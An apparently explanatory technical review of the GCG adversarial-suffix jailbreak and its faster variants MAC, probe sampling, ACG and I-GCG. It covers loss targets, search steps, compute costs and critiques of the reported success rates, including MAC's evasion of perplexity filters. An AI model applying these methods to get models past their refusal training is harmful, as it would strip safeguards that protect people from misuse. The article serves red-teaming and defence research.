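# Faster and stronger versions of the GCG attack: MAC, probe sampling, ACG and I-GCG

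## How does GCG work, and why is it slow?

Companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Researchers call a prompt that gets an answer anyway a jailbreak, and people wrote the early ones by hand. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), creates jailbreaks automatically. It starts with a request that a model refuses and searches for an adversarial suffix, a short string of tokens that gets the model to answer when added to the end of the request. Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write text. The suffix is usually 20 tokens long and mostly looks like gibberish.

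GCG worked much better than earlier automatic attacks, but it can take a quarter of a million evaluations of the model for a single request. In 2024 several groups published versions that aimed to use less computation, succeed more often, or both, including MAC, probe sampling, ACG and I-GCG. These four all keep GCG's basic loop and change one or two parts of it.

### Why anyone optimises a suffix

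GCG requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and therefore its gradients (derivatives that measure how a small change in the input would change the output). Developers have this access to their own models, but outsiders have it only for models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama 2 or the chatbot Vicuna.

A suffix can also transfer, meaning it works on a model other than the one the attacker optimised it on. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and a similar open model, Guanaco, and tried several on each of 388 requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of the requests against GPT-3.5, 46.9% against GPT-4 and 2.1% against Claude 2. These were 2023 models, and the researchers warned the companies before publishing.

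Defenders use the attack too. In *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, Zhang and Wei (2024) argue that developers need efficient white-box attacks for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Gray Swan, a company that some of GCG's inventors helped to found, released *nanoGCG* (2024), a software package for this kind of testing. In *TROPT*, an open-source library of suffix optimisers, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) list current uses that include jailbreak benchmarks, tests of new defences, and adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on the attacks that broke it.

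Speed matters for both testing defences and adversarial training. A defence tested only against a weak attack can look safer than it is. Adversarial training needs a steady supply of new suffixes, and *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* reports that GCG can take up to an hour to find one for a hard request.

### What the search minimises

The attacker has to turn "the model complies" into a number. Zou and colleagues do this with a target string, the opening of a compliant reply, which begins "Sure, here is" and goes on to restate the request. The loss is then

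L = −log p(target | request + suffix)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the target string after reading the request and the suffix. Lower is better for the attacker. With natural logarithms, a loss of 13.8 corresponds to a one-in-a-million chance of that opening, a loss of 2.3 to a 10% chance, and a loss of 0 to certainty. Language models predict one token at a time, so the probability of the whole string is a product over its tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, and the loss is a sum:

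L = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | request + suffix + t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

To compute this, the attacker appends the target string to the prompt, runs the model over the whole text once (a forward pass), and reads off the probability of each target token. The model does not have to generate any text, so evaluating a suffix takes one forward pass.

Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer as the target, but decided against it because many different answers would satisfy a request and a full answer fits only one request. A target of just "Sure" is too unspecific, since a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would score well. Restating the request in the target makes it harder for such a suffix to score well.

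GCG assumes that a model that has begun to comply will continue, but sometimes it doesn't. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes replies that open with the target string and then refuse. A low loss therefore makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### One step of the search

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even the suffixes that differ from the current one in a single token number about 640,000, far too many to evaluate at every step. GCG uses the gradient to narrow them down. With the settings of Zou and colleagues, a step goes as follows:

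1. Run the model forward on the request, the current suffix and the target string, then run it backward to get the gradient. For each suffix position this yields one number per vocabulary token, a rough estimate of how the loss would respond if that token took the position.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens that promise the largest drop in loss. This number is the "k" in "top-k". Over 20 positions it makes 5,120 possible replacements.
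3. Build a batch of B = 512 candidates. Each candidate is a copy of the current suffix with one change: a random position receives a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Evaluate all 512 candidates, with one forward pass each. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the current suffix.

The search can start from an arbitrary string, such as a row of exclamation marks, and runs for up to 500 steps. It is called "greedy" because each step takes the best available candidate, and "coordinate" because only one position changes at a time.

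Two details of the loop waste computation. In the published algorithm, the best of the 512 candidates replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, so a step can undo earlier progress. GCG also keeps no record of the suffixes it has visited. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Faster-GCG* that the search can therefore alternate between the same two suffixes, evaluating a full batch of candidates each time.

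Most of GCG's components come from earlier work. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, also shortlists tokens by gradient and then evaluates a batch of candidates, but it uses the whole batch on one position chosen in advance, while GCG spreads the batch over all positions. Zou and colleagues compared the two with equal batch sizes on a task in which the model had to output an exact string. AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the strings on Vicuna-7B and 3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while GCG succeeded for 88% and 57%.

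### Why the gradient can only suggest

Inside the model every token corresponds to an embedding, a long vector of numbers. The gradient describes what happens to the loss when such a vector moves a tiny distance. Replacing a token moves it all the way to another token's vector. Li and colleagues write the estimate behind GCG as a first-order Taylor approximation. If Xⱼ is the embedding of the current token and Xₖ that of a possible replacement, then

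L(Xₖ) ≈ L(Xⱼ) + (∂L/∂Xⱼ)ᵀ (Xₖ − Xⱼ)

The terms that involve only Xⱼ are the same for every replacement, so GCG can rank the replacements by (∂L/∂Xⱼ)ᵀ Xₖ, which the backward pass supplies. The approximation is good when Xₖ is close to Xⱼ, but a language model's embeddings are scattered, and a token that ranks very well by gradient may well make the loss worse. GCG therefore runs forward passes to measure each candidate's loss exactly.

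Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, which gave 14 optimisers the same computing budget, roughly indicates how much the gradient and the candidate evaluations each contribute. HotFlip, a 2018 method that chooses token swaps using only the gradient and never evaluates candidates, came last. RAL, which replaces the gradient with random numbers and relies only on the evaluations, did about as well as GCG, with an average rank of about 5 to GCG's 4.5. RAL also uses smaller batches and differs from GCG in other details, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's effect, but it suggests that GCG's performance comes mostly from the evaluations.

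### What a run costs

The evaluations also account for nearly all of the computation. A full run for one request has 500 steps with 512 evaluations each, or 256,000 forward passes. The gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass per step. Hu and colleagues assume a backward pass takes no more computation than a forward pass, because the attacker needs derivatives for the input and not for the weights. On that assumption, the gradients add 1,000 passes, or 0.4% of a total of 257,000. Hu and colleagues print a total ten times as large, which must be a mistake, since the compute ratios they report are only consistent with 257,000.

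In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) timed GCG on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. One step took 4.8 seconds on Vicuna-7B and 9.2 seconds on Llama-2-7B-Chat. At 9.2 seconds per step, a 500-step run takes about 77 minutes, and running the attack on 500 requests one after another would take almost four weeks.

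Many runs finish sooner because the attacker can check during the run whether the current suffix works and stop if it does. Hu and colleagues did this and measured an average of 3.0 minutes per request on Vicuna, where 98% of runs stopped early. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, only 53% stopped early, and the average was 20.6 minutes. So 256,000 is a maximum, which a run reaches when the request is hard or the attack fails.

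A universal suffix, one that works for many requests, can take far more compute to find. Zou and colleagues optimised such suffixes on 25 requests by summing the losses, so each candidate needs a forward pass for each request included so far. With all 25 included from the start, 500 steps would take 6.4 million passes. They instead began with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on the earlier ones. This took fewer passes and gave better results.

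### Where the later methods intervene

The 2024 methods keep this loop but change one or more of four parts: how it proposes candidates, how it evaluates them, how many tokens it replaces per step, and the target and starting point it uses. ACG (Accelerated Coordinate Gradient) comes from the AI-testing company Haize Labs.

| Part of the loop | Original GCG | Later methods |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing candidates | Shortlist from the current gradient only | MAC (Zhang and Wei) adds momentum, a running average of past gradients |
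| Evaluating candidates | The target model evaluates all 512 | Probe sampling (Zhao and colleagues) screens them with a small draft model |
| Tokens replaced per step | One | ACG (Haize Labs) and I-GCG (Jia and colleagues) replace several |
| Target string and starting suffix | "Sure, here is" plus the request; arbitrary tokens | I-GCG changes both |

Faster-GCG, by Li and colleagues, also belongs in the first row because it penalises replacement tokens whose embeddings are far from the current token's, where the Taylor estimate is poor.

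Unlike the other changes, a new target string alters the loss itself, so the same loss on two different targets doesn't mean that the attacks worked equally well. I-GCG as a whole should therefore be compared with the other methods by how often the attacks succeed.

### How researchers measure success and speed

Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the attack worked. Most of the papers take their requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built for their own experiments. They wrote 100 harmful strings and 50 harmful instructions by hand, then had a chatbot without safety training produce more in the same style, for a total of about 500 of each. The attack succeeds on a string only if the model outputs it exactly, and on an instruction if the model makes any reasonable attempt to carry it out.

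AdvBench contains duplicates, and researchers select requests from it differently. Jia and colleagues removed repeated requests and kept 50. Zhao and colleagues took the first 100, Zhang and Wei took a random 100, and Hu and colleagues used all 520 instructions in the released file. With 50 requests, one additional success raises the ASR by two percentage points.

Researchers also have to judge whether a reply complies with the request. The simplest check is to search the reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count the attack as a success if none appear. Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and Wei both use this check. It can wrongly count a rambling, useless reply as a success, and a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal. Zhang and Wei acknowledge the problem but consider the comparison between attack methods fair, which is reasonable as long as the errors affect each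 method about equally.

Other groups use a language model as the judge. Hu and colleagues use a yes-or-no classifier, and Ben-Tov and Sharif use StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful a reply is. Zou and colleagues relied on human judgement, which is slower, where a reply was ambiguous. Jia and colleagues apply a phrase check, then GPT-3.5, then check the remaining replies by hand.

For plain GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a separate suffix for each request, Zou and colleagues report an ASR of 56%, Hu and colleagues 53.8% and Zhao and colleagues 69%. Differences in the judge, the code and the selection of requests could each explain part of that spread, which is larger than some of the gains over GCG reported for later methods.

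Speed is also hard to measure. Counting steps is simple and does not depend on the hardware, but a method can take fewer steps by doing more work in each one. Wall-clock time measures how long the user waits, but it depends heavily on the machine and the code. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their own version of GCG with Gray Swan's package, using the same settings, the same chip and the same 500 steps. Their version took about 60 minutes on average and the package took about 149, with nearly the same final loss.

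A count of FLOPs (floating-point operations, or pieces of arithmetic) avoids that problem but doesn't reflect how well a chip can run them in parallel. Zhao and colleagues found that on Llama 2, probe sampling cut the FLOPs per step by a factor of 5.0 but the time by a factor of only 3.5.

An attack can also take much less time than its maximum budget implies. Hu and colleagues capped their own attack, ADC, at 93% of GCG's budget, and it finished in 11.1 minutes on average, compared with 20.6 for GCG. Much of the difference probably comes from early stopping, since 96% of the ADC runs ended before the limit. A shared budget in FLOPs at least gives every method the same amount of arithmetic. Ben-Tov and Sharif set theirs at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per run, roughly what one run of the original GCG uses on the models they tested, and ranked the methods by the lowest loss each one reached.

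## How do momentum and probe sampling speed up the search?

Momentum is meant to reduce the number of steps GCG needs, and probe sampling is meant to reduce the computation each step takes. Both methods still change only one token per step.

### Momentum averages the gradients

GCG computes a new gradient at every step and throws the old one away. Zhang and Wei think this makes the search unstable, because the tokens that look promising can vary from one step, or one request, to the next. Their method, MAC (Momentum Accelerated GCG), keeps a running average g of the gradients and updates it at every step:

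g ← μg + (1 − μ)gₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient at the current suffix, and μ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old average is kept. MAC builds its shortlists from g instead of gₜ, and the rest of the step is the same as in GCG. With μ = 0, MAC is exactly GCG. With μ = 0.6, the current gradient has a weight of 0.4, the previous one 0.24 and the one before that 0.144, so a gradient has almost no influence after five or six steps.

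For example, suppose one suffix position has two possible replacement tokens, A and B, and μ = 0.6. A negative number means the replacement is predicted to lower the loss. The average starts as the gradient of the initial suffix, so the first step is the same as in GCG.

| Step | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
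| 2 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.40 | −0.28 |

At step 2 the average for A is 0.6 × (−1.0) + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.40. GCG would now rank B ahead of A, but MAC still ranks A first. If the gradients at step 3 are the same as at step 2, A's average rises to −0.04, B's falls to −0.33, and B moves ahead. The averaging therefore keeps one unusual gradient from reordering the shortlist while still letting a lasting change do so. It adds a few multiplications and no extra passes through the model, so a MAC step takes practically the same compute as a GCG step.

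The idea of adding momentum to an attack comes from work on image classifiers. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) reported that momentum stabilised the direction of the updates and helped the attack escape poor local optima. The team won both attack competitions at the NIPS machine-learning conference that year. But an attack on an image can follow the gradient directly, by changing every pixel slightly. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token substitutions, so a better gradient can help less. Momentum also includes older gradients, which were computed for suffixes that the search has since replaced.

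### Momentum hardly helps with a single request

Zhang and Wei tested MAC on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B with 100 AdvBench requests and judged success with the refusal-phrase check. They used batches of 256 candidates and stopped after 20 epochs, each a single pass over the training requests. For a single request, that means at most 20 steps and 5,120 evaluations, or 2% of GCG's usual budget. The experiments cover only the beginning of a search, on two models that are fairly easy to attack, so they don't show whether momentum helps with hard requests that need hundreds of steps.

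The table gives the results on Vicuna, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets for the attack on many requests.

| μ | ASR, one request | Steps, one request | Average ASR, many requests | Maximum ASR, many requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GCG) | 75.0% | 12.62 | 38.1% (8.7) | 72.7% (15.4) |
| 0.2 | 76.6% | 12.37 | 35.9% (6.0) | 74.9% (15.3) |
| 0.4 | 76.2% | 12.46 | 44.3% (7.3) | 81.9% (12.5) |
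| 0.6 | 76.0% | 12.55 | 48.6% (15.0) | 86.1% (9.0) |
| 0.8 | 72.4% | 13.05 | 43.4% (13.7) | 83.8% (9.2) |

For single requests, moderate momentum raised the ASR by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points and cut the number of steps by at most 2%. The standard deviation of the ASR across individual runs was 1.2 points for GCG and 2.1 to 4.8 points for MAC at these settings, so the gain could easily be due to chance. At μ = 0.8, MAC did worse than GCG, which Zhang and Wei attribute to too much emphasis on stability.

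On Mistral, μ = 0.6 raised the ASR from 83.8% to 87.2%, a clearer gain than on Vicuna, but the number of steps barely changed (5.88 to 5.77). Mistral is also a weak test of an attack, because by the same refusal-phrase check it complied with 42.5% of the requests without any suffix.

### Momentum helps more when one suffix must serve many requests

To find a universal suffix, MAC works through the training requests one at a time. For each request, it computes the gradient, adds it to the running average, and updates the suffix. The shortlist for the fifth request therefore still reflects the previous four. Momentum suits this attack better than the single-request attack because the average tends to favor tokens that help with most requests over tokens that help with only one.

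Zhang and Wei split their 100 requests into five groups of 20, optimised a suffix on each group, and tested each suffix on all 100. In their pseudocode an epoch visits all 20 training requests, which would make 400 updates in 20 epochs, but they also describe the run as only 20 steps. With μ = 0.6 the average ASR on Vicuna rose from 38.1% to 48.6%. But the five runs varied a lot, and the difference isn't significant in a simple t-test on the published means and standard deviations.

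Momentum may also be partly making up for a limitation of the baseline in this experiment. The baseline is MAC with μ = 0, which computes each gradient from one request and retains no gradients from the others. In Zou and colleagues' own universal attack, which sums the losses, each gradient already reflects several requests. Zhang and Wei mention larger batches of requests as future work.

The rise in maximum ASR from 72.7% to 86.1% should be read with more caution. Zhang and Wei tested the suffixes from the whole run on the 100 test requests and kept the highest score. As they point out, an attacker would have all these suffixes, but the attacker would still have to work out which one is best, whereas they chose it using the test results. This inflates any method's score, especially if its success rate fluctuates during the run. The attack also optimised the suffix on 20 of the 100 test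 requests. The comparison with GCG has some value because both methods get the same treatment, but 86.1% is not an estimate of how often a suffix would work on new requests.

The gains on Mistral were smaller. At μ = 0.6, the average ASR rose from 58.7% to 61.9% and the maximum from 80.3% to 82.5%. Transfer between the two models improved a little. Suffixes from Mistral succeeded against Vicuna 12.3% of the time, up from 11.3%, and suffixes from Vicuna succeeded against Mistral 51.3% of the time, up from 46.0%.

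Most surprisingly, MAC withstood a perplexity filter much better than GCG did. Such a filter rejects prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability, which catches most gibberish. On Vicuna, the filter cut GCG's ASR from 72.7% to 28.0%, but MAC's only from 86.1% to 76.0%. MAC also had a higher ASR than GCG against two defences that add text to the prompt: a reminder to behave responsibly (75.0% vs 65.8%) and an example of a refusal (62.5% vs 35.8%).

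Zhang and Wei conclude that momentum produces suffixes with lower perplexity, which they call an unexpected benefit. But MAC's loss does not reward natural text, and they infer the lower perplexity from the filter's decisions without reporting measurements of it. The result could also be due to chance. A universal suffix is the same for every request, so the filter will tend to let it through nearly always or hardly ever. With so few suffixes per method, one or two that happened to pass could produce most of the gap.

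In later tests under equal computing budgets, Ben-Tov and Sharif placed MAC slightly ahead of GCG, by less than their benchmark can reliably distinguish.

### Probe sampling screens candidates with a small model

Better shortlists can't save much time if each step still needs 512 passes through the large model. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) aims to reduce the number of those passes. It adapts speculative sampling, which speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens and the large model accept or reject them. Speculative sampling relies on each token following from the ones before it, but GCG's candidates are independent of each other, so the draft model needs a different role.

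In probe sampling it acts as a filter. GCG produces its 512 candidates as usual, and then:

1. The draft model computes the loss of all 512 candidates. In the main experiments this is GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, under 2% of Llama-2-7B's.
2. At the same time, the target model computes the loss of a random sample of 32 candidates, called the probe set.
3. The attack ranks these 32 candidates by each model's losses and measures how well the two rankings agree.
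4. It keeps the candidates with the lowest draft losses. The better the agreement, the fewer it keeps.
5. The target model evaluates the candidates that remain. The best one, from either this filtered set or the probe set, becomes the current suffix.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which for k candidates without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (k(k² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between candidate i's two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With an agreement score α, a batch of B candidates and a reduction factor R, the attack keeps (1 − α) × B/R candidates. Zhao and colleagues chose R = 8, so with B = 512 it keeps (1 − α) × 64.

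For example, suppose a probe set has four candidates, which the target model ranks 1, 2, 3, 4. If the draft model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The attack then keeps 0.2 × 64, or about 12 candidates. If the draft model ranks them 3, 2, 1, 4, the sum is 8, ρ is 0.2, and the attack keeps about 51. A real probe set adds 32 evaluations, so the target model performs 44 in the first case and 83 in the second, compared with 512 in GCG.

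The preprint describes α as a rescaled score between 0 and 1, but the code in its appendix uses ρ itself, as in this example. The reported scores also look like plain ρ. GPT-2's average agreement with Llama 2 was 0.45, which would be no better than chance on the rescaled score, where 0.5 means unrelated rankings.

Agreement changes as the suffix changes, so the attack measures it again at every step. Within a step, every candidate differs from the same suffix by one token, so a sample of 32 should represent the rest.

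### The 5.6-fold speed-up includes simulated annealing

Zhao and colleagues also combined probe sampling with simulated annealing, an older optimisation technique. GCG accepts a new suffix even if it is worse than the current one, but with annealing the attack may reject it and keep the current one. In its usual form, annealing accepts a suffix whose loss is higher by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls during the run. It accepts an increase of 0.1 90% of the time at T = 1 but only 14% at T = 0.05.

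GCG needs a large batch partly so that its best candidate usually improves on the current suffix. Annealing saves time because an attack that can reject a bad step can use a smaller batch.

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 100 AdvBench instructions, the results were:

| Method | ASR, one suffix per request | ASR, universal suffix on test requests | Speed-up per step | Trillion FLOPs per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
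| GCG | 69% | 84% | 1× | 202.3 |
| GCG with annealing | 68% | 88% | 3.4× | 50.6 |
| Probe sampling | 81% | 93% | 3.5× | 40.7 |
| Probe sampling with annealing | 74% | 91% | 5.6× | 32.3 |

The 5.6-fold speed-up in the abstract is the figure in the last row, for probe sampling and annealing combined. Probe sampling alone is 3.5 times as fast as GCG, and annealing alone, which needs no second model, is almost as fast. Adding probe sampling to annealed GCG makes it about 1.6 times as fast. By Zhao and colleagues' timing, a full GCG run would drop from 77 minutes to about 22 with probe sampling and about 14 with both.

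The speed-ups were smaller on Vicuna, at 2.1 times for probe sampling alone, 2.3 times for annealing alone and 3.2 times for the two combined. They were larger when the attack had to make Llama 2 output an exact harmful string, at 4.1 times for probe sampling and 6.3 times for the combination. Gray Swan reports a speed-up of at most 2.9 times for the version of probe sampling in its package.

### The higher success rate is harder to explain

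Probe sampling is faster than GCG and also succeeds more often. The higher success rate is harder to explain, because GCG measures all 512 losses exactly. From the same batch, probe sampling's filter can at best find the same candidate, and it will often miss it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the misses help by adding randomness that keeps a greedy search from getting stuck, much as noise can help in training neural networks.

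Their ablations, experiments that vary one part of the method at a time, give some reason to doubt this. On a separate set of 100 requests, plain GCG reached an ASR of 66% and probe sampling with its standard settings reached 85%. One test enlarged the probe set to include all 512 candidates. The target model then evaluates every candidate, and under the published algorithm the attack picks the best one, exactly as GCG does. This removes the added randomness, so the ASR should return to about 66%, but it was 87%. Chance or some other difference between the two programs must explain that gap, and the same cause could explain the gain from 69% to 81% in the main results.

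Zhao and colleagues tried several measures of agreement, including Kendall's tau and Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. These two are equal when there are no ties, yet the attack reached 74% with one and 79% with the other. A five-point difference between two settings can therefore arise by chance and doesn't mean much.

The larger differences are more informative:

- **Filtered set.** With R = 64, which leaves at most eight candidates when α is positive, a step took 2.0 seconds instead of 2.6, but the ASR dropped to 60%. With R = 1 a step took 5.2 seconds and the ASR was 79%.
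- **Probe set.** Sampling only eight candidates cut the ASR to 64%, presumably because so small a sample measures agreement badly. Sampling 128 took 3.4 seconds per step and reached 86%, about the same as with 32.
- **Fixed agreement.** When the attack skipped the measurement and always kept 64 candidates, it reached 81% at 3.0 seconds per step, against 85% at 2.6 seconds for the adaptive version.

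The last comparison suggests that most of the speedup comes from having a filter at all, since adjusting its size at every step cuts the time by only about another 14%.

### A larger draft model is not always better

Zhao and colleagues compared seven draft models on the same 100 validation requests, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the target. The three draft models with more than a billion parameters needed two GPUs.

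| Draft model | Parameters | Average agreement | ASR | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.45 | 85% | 2.60 |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 0.51 | 81% | 2.82 |
| Flan-T5 | 248 million | 0.61 | 57% | 3.89 |
| BART | 406 million | 0.46 | 76% | 2.93 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 0.52 | 72% | 3.38 |
| Phi | 1.3 billion | 0.52 | 82% | 4.83 |
| Sheared-LLaMA | 1.3 billion | 0.35 | 91% | 3.93 |

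Sheared-LLaMA did best, even though it had the lowest agreement score of the seven. Zhao and colleagues think it did best because it is a cut-down version of Llama 2, but if that made it better at predicting Llama 2's losses, its agreement score should be high. Flan-T5 had the highest agreement score and the worst ASR, below plain GCG's 66%.

One possible reason is that a high score makes the attack keep fewer candidates, about 25 per step with Flan-T5 compared with about 42 with Sheared-LLaMA. The score also covers the whole range of candidates, while the attack only needs the draft model to identify the few best ones. A draft model could score high by ranking the mediocre candidates correctly and still discard the best one. GPT-2 remains the practical choice because it was the fastest and fits on the same GPU as the target.

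Adding GPT-2 as a second model kept total memory use on an 80-gigabyte A100 close to that of plain GCG, because GPT-2 is small and the target model has far fewer candidates to process. Other ways to save time were less successful. Compiling the model with PyTorch only reduced a step from 2.60 to 2.54 seconds, and in preliminary trials, storing the model's weights in 4-bit precision lowered the ASR considerably.

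Screening with a draft model can also speed up other methods that evaluate many prompts and keep the best. In the conference version, Zhao and colleagues report speed-ups of 1.8 times for AutoPrompt and 2.4 times for both APE and AutoDAN. APE has a language model write candidate instructions for a task, and AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.

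## What do ACG and I-GCG gain by changing several tokens at once?

GCG keeps only the best candidate from each step, even if many others also improved on the current suffix. ACG and I-GCG try to make more progress per step by replacing several tokens at once (a multi-coordinate update). I-GCG also uses a different target string and starting suffix, so its overall results don't isolate the effect of the multi-coordinate update.

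### Two good replacements can cancel each other out

Replacements that each lower the loss may not lower it when combined. For example, replacing "always" with "never" turns "She is always punctual" into a complaint, and so does replacing "punctual" with "late". Making both replacements gives "She is never late", which is praise again.

The same can happen with a suffix. If one replacement changes the loss by Δ₁ and another, at a different position, changes it by Δ₂, then making both changes it by

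Δ₁ + Δ₂ + I

where I is the interaction between them. GCG's gradient estimate treats each position separately and leaves I out. Measuring the two candidates one at a time doesn't reveal it either, so the attack has to run the model on the combined suffix.

There are far too many combinations to test them all. A batch of 512 covers about a tenth of the 5,120 shortlisted replacements, but only 0.004% of the roughly 12.5 million possible pairs of them.

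An attack therefore needs a way to choose which combinations to test. It can change several positions at random in each candidate, or test single replacements first and then combine the best. MAGIC, the attack in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), uses the gradient to rule out unpromising positions and then samples replacements for several of the remaining ones at once.

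### ACG and the features that nanoGCG took from it

Haize Labs presented its attack in March 2024 in a blog post titled *Making a SOTA Adversarial Attack on LLMs 38x Faster* ("SOTA" stands for state of the art). Gray Swan credits the post for two optional features of nanoGCG:

- **Multi-position swapping.** Each candidate differs from the current suffix at several positions instead of one. The user sets the number, and it stays the same for the whole run. Large changes may help early on, when the suffix is still arbitrary, but later they are more likely to break something that already works.
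- **An attack buffer.** The program stores some of the best suffixes it has found and continues from the best of them, so a bad step no longer undoes earlier progress. Gray Swan credits this idea to another paper as well.

Both features are off by default, so nanoGCG with its standard settings runs plain GCG for 250 steps instead of the usual 500. The package also includes ordinary engineering improvements, such as storing the model's intermediate results for the text before the suffix. That text is the same for every candidate, so the model only has to process it once.

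The 38-fold speed-up is hard to compare with the gains reported for other methods. It could refer to the time per step, the time until an attack succeeds, or the number of successes within a time limit, and these can differ greatly for the same attack. It also depends on the target model and on how efficient Haize Labs' baseline GCG code was. *Claudini* (2026), which gave more than 30 attacks the same FLOP budget, reports a higher average loss for ACG than for plain GCG.

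### I-GCG merges replacements that it has already tested

I-GCG starts each step like GCG, by measuring the loss of a batch of candidates that each replace one token. It then merges the p candidates with the lowest loss. Jia and colleagues use a batch of 256 and p = 7 in their experiments.

Call the current suffix S₀, the best single-token candidate S₁, the second best S₂, and so on. The merged suffixes are M₁, M₂ and so on, and M₀ is the same as S₀. The token at position j of the i-th merged suffix is then

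Mᵢ[j] = Sᵢ[j] if Sᵢ[j] ≠ S₀[j], and Mᵢ₋₁[j] otherwise.

Each merged suffix adds one more replacement to the previous one. As an example with invented losses, suppose the current suffix is A B C D, with a loss of 2.00, and the three best candidates put X at position 2, Y at position 4 and Z at position 2, respectively.

| Rank | Single-token candidate | Loss | Merged suffix | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
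| 1 | A X C D | 1.70 | A X C D | 1.70 |
| 2 | A B C Y | 1.75 | A X C Y | 1.50 |
| 3 | A Z C D | 1.80 | A Z C Y | 1.85 |

The third merged suffix contains Z instead of X because both replacements are for position 2, and the later one overwrites the earlier. I-GCG measures the loss of each merged suffix and picks the lowest, here A X C Y, which changes two tokens. If X and Y had worked badly together and the loss of A X C Y had been 1.90, the attack would have picked A X C D, which changes only one. Jia and colleagues call the update "automatic" because the measured losses determine how many tokens change.

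The first merged suffix is always the best single-token candidate, so with the same batch, an I-GCG step never ends with a higher loss than a GCG step would. Merging also adds little computation, since the model evaluates at most seven suffixes beyond the 256. On an A100, the time per step rose from 5.41 to 5.50 seconds.

But the rule tests only a few of the possible combinations. If the second replacement clashes with the first, the later merged suffixes usually contain both. The attack won't try the first and third replacements without the second unless one of them overwrites it.

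### Merging alone saves about a sixth of the time

Jia and colleagues tested the merging rule alone on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 50 AdvBench requests with a limit of 1,000 steps each. The ASR rose from 54% to 72%, the average number of steps fell from 510 to 418, and the total time fell from 38.3 to 31.9 hours. Their ablation table lists 38.3 hours both with and without merging, but the figure with merging must be a misprint, because 50 requests averaging 418 steps at 5.5 seconds per step take 31.9 hours.

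This gain is much smaller than the one they saw when choosing p. They tuned p on a single request, for which GCG took about 2,000 steps to converge and merging with p = 7 took about 400.

Most of the steps in the larger test went to requests on which the attack failed. If every failed run used all 1,000 steps, GCG's 23 failures took 23,000 of its 25,500 steps, and its 27 successful runs averaged only 93. With merging, 14 runs failed and the 36 successful ones averaged 192 steps. The total fell because nine more runs succeeded before reaching the limit. Merging may also have sped up the requests GCG already succeeded on, but we can't tell from the averages, because the nine additional requests were probably harder.

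Nine requests out of 50 are fairly weak evidence on their own, but Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison with shortlists of 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens per position, and merging raised the ASR by 18 to 26 percentage points each time. Merging also helped in an attack that doesn't use gradients. When they used random search to get prompts past an image generator's filter, adding their update rule raised the ASR from 57% to 75%.

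*Claudini* also reports that an attack it lists as MC-GCG, which appears to be this update rule, reaches a lower average loss than GCG. The attack it calls I-GCG appears to be a different one with the same abbreviation.

### The new target and the reused suffix

I-GCG's target string still begins with "Sure" and restates the request, but between the two it has a clause in which the model describes its own output as harmful. Jia and colleagues added this clause because they expected that a model that had already called its answer harmful would be less likely to refuse after beginning to comply. The disadvantage is that it is harder to make the model produce a longer and stranger opening.

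The added clause doesn't have to call the output harmful. With the rest of I-GCG in place, the attack succeeded on all 50 requests with each of six clauses that did, and also with two that only promised to answer any request. Without an added clause, the ASR was 92%. Clauses in which the model called its output safe or secure lowered it to 86% and 88%, a difference of only two or three requests.

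The other change is to the starting suffix, which is arbitrary in GCG. Jia and colleagues noticed that the loss falls much faster for some kinds of request than for others, and that fraud was among the easy categories on Llama 2. They therefore ran the attack on one request about shoplifting for up to 1,000 steps and used the resulting suffix as the starting point for all the other requests, with a limit of 500 steps each.

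The published examples suggest why this works. The finished suffixes for different requests end in nearly the same tokens as the starting suffix, including fragments of the new target string, and differ mainly at the beginning. The attack seems to find a largely reusable ending once and then adapt the rest to each request. The starting suffix resembles a universal suffix in this way, although the attack still adjusts it when it fails.

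I-GCG reached a 100% success rate whether the starting suffix came from an easy, random or hard request, but the average number of steps was 55 when that request was easy, 78 when it was random and 112 when it was hard.

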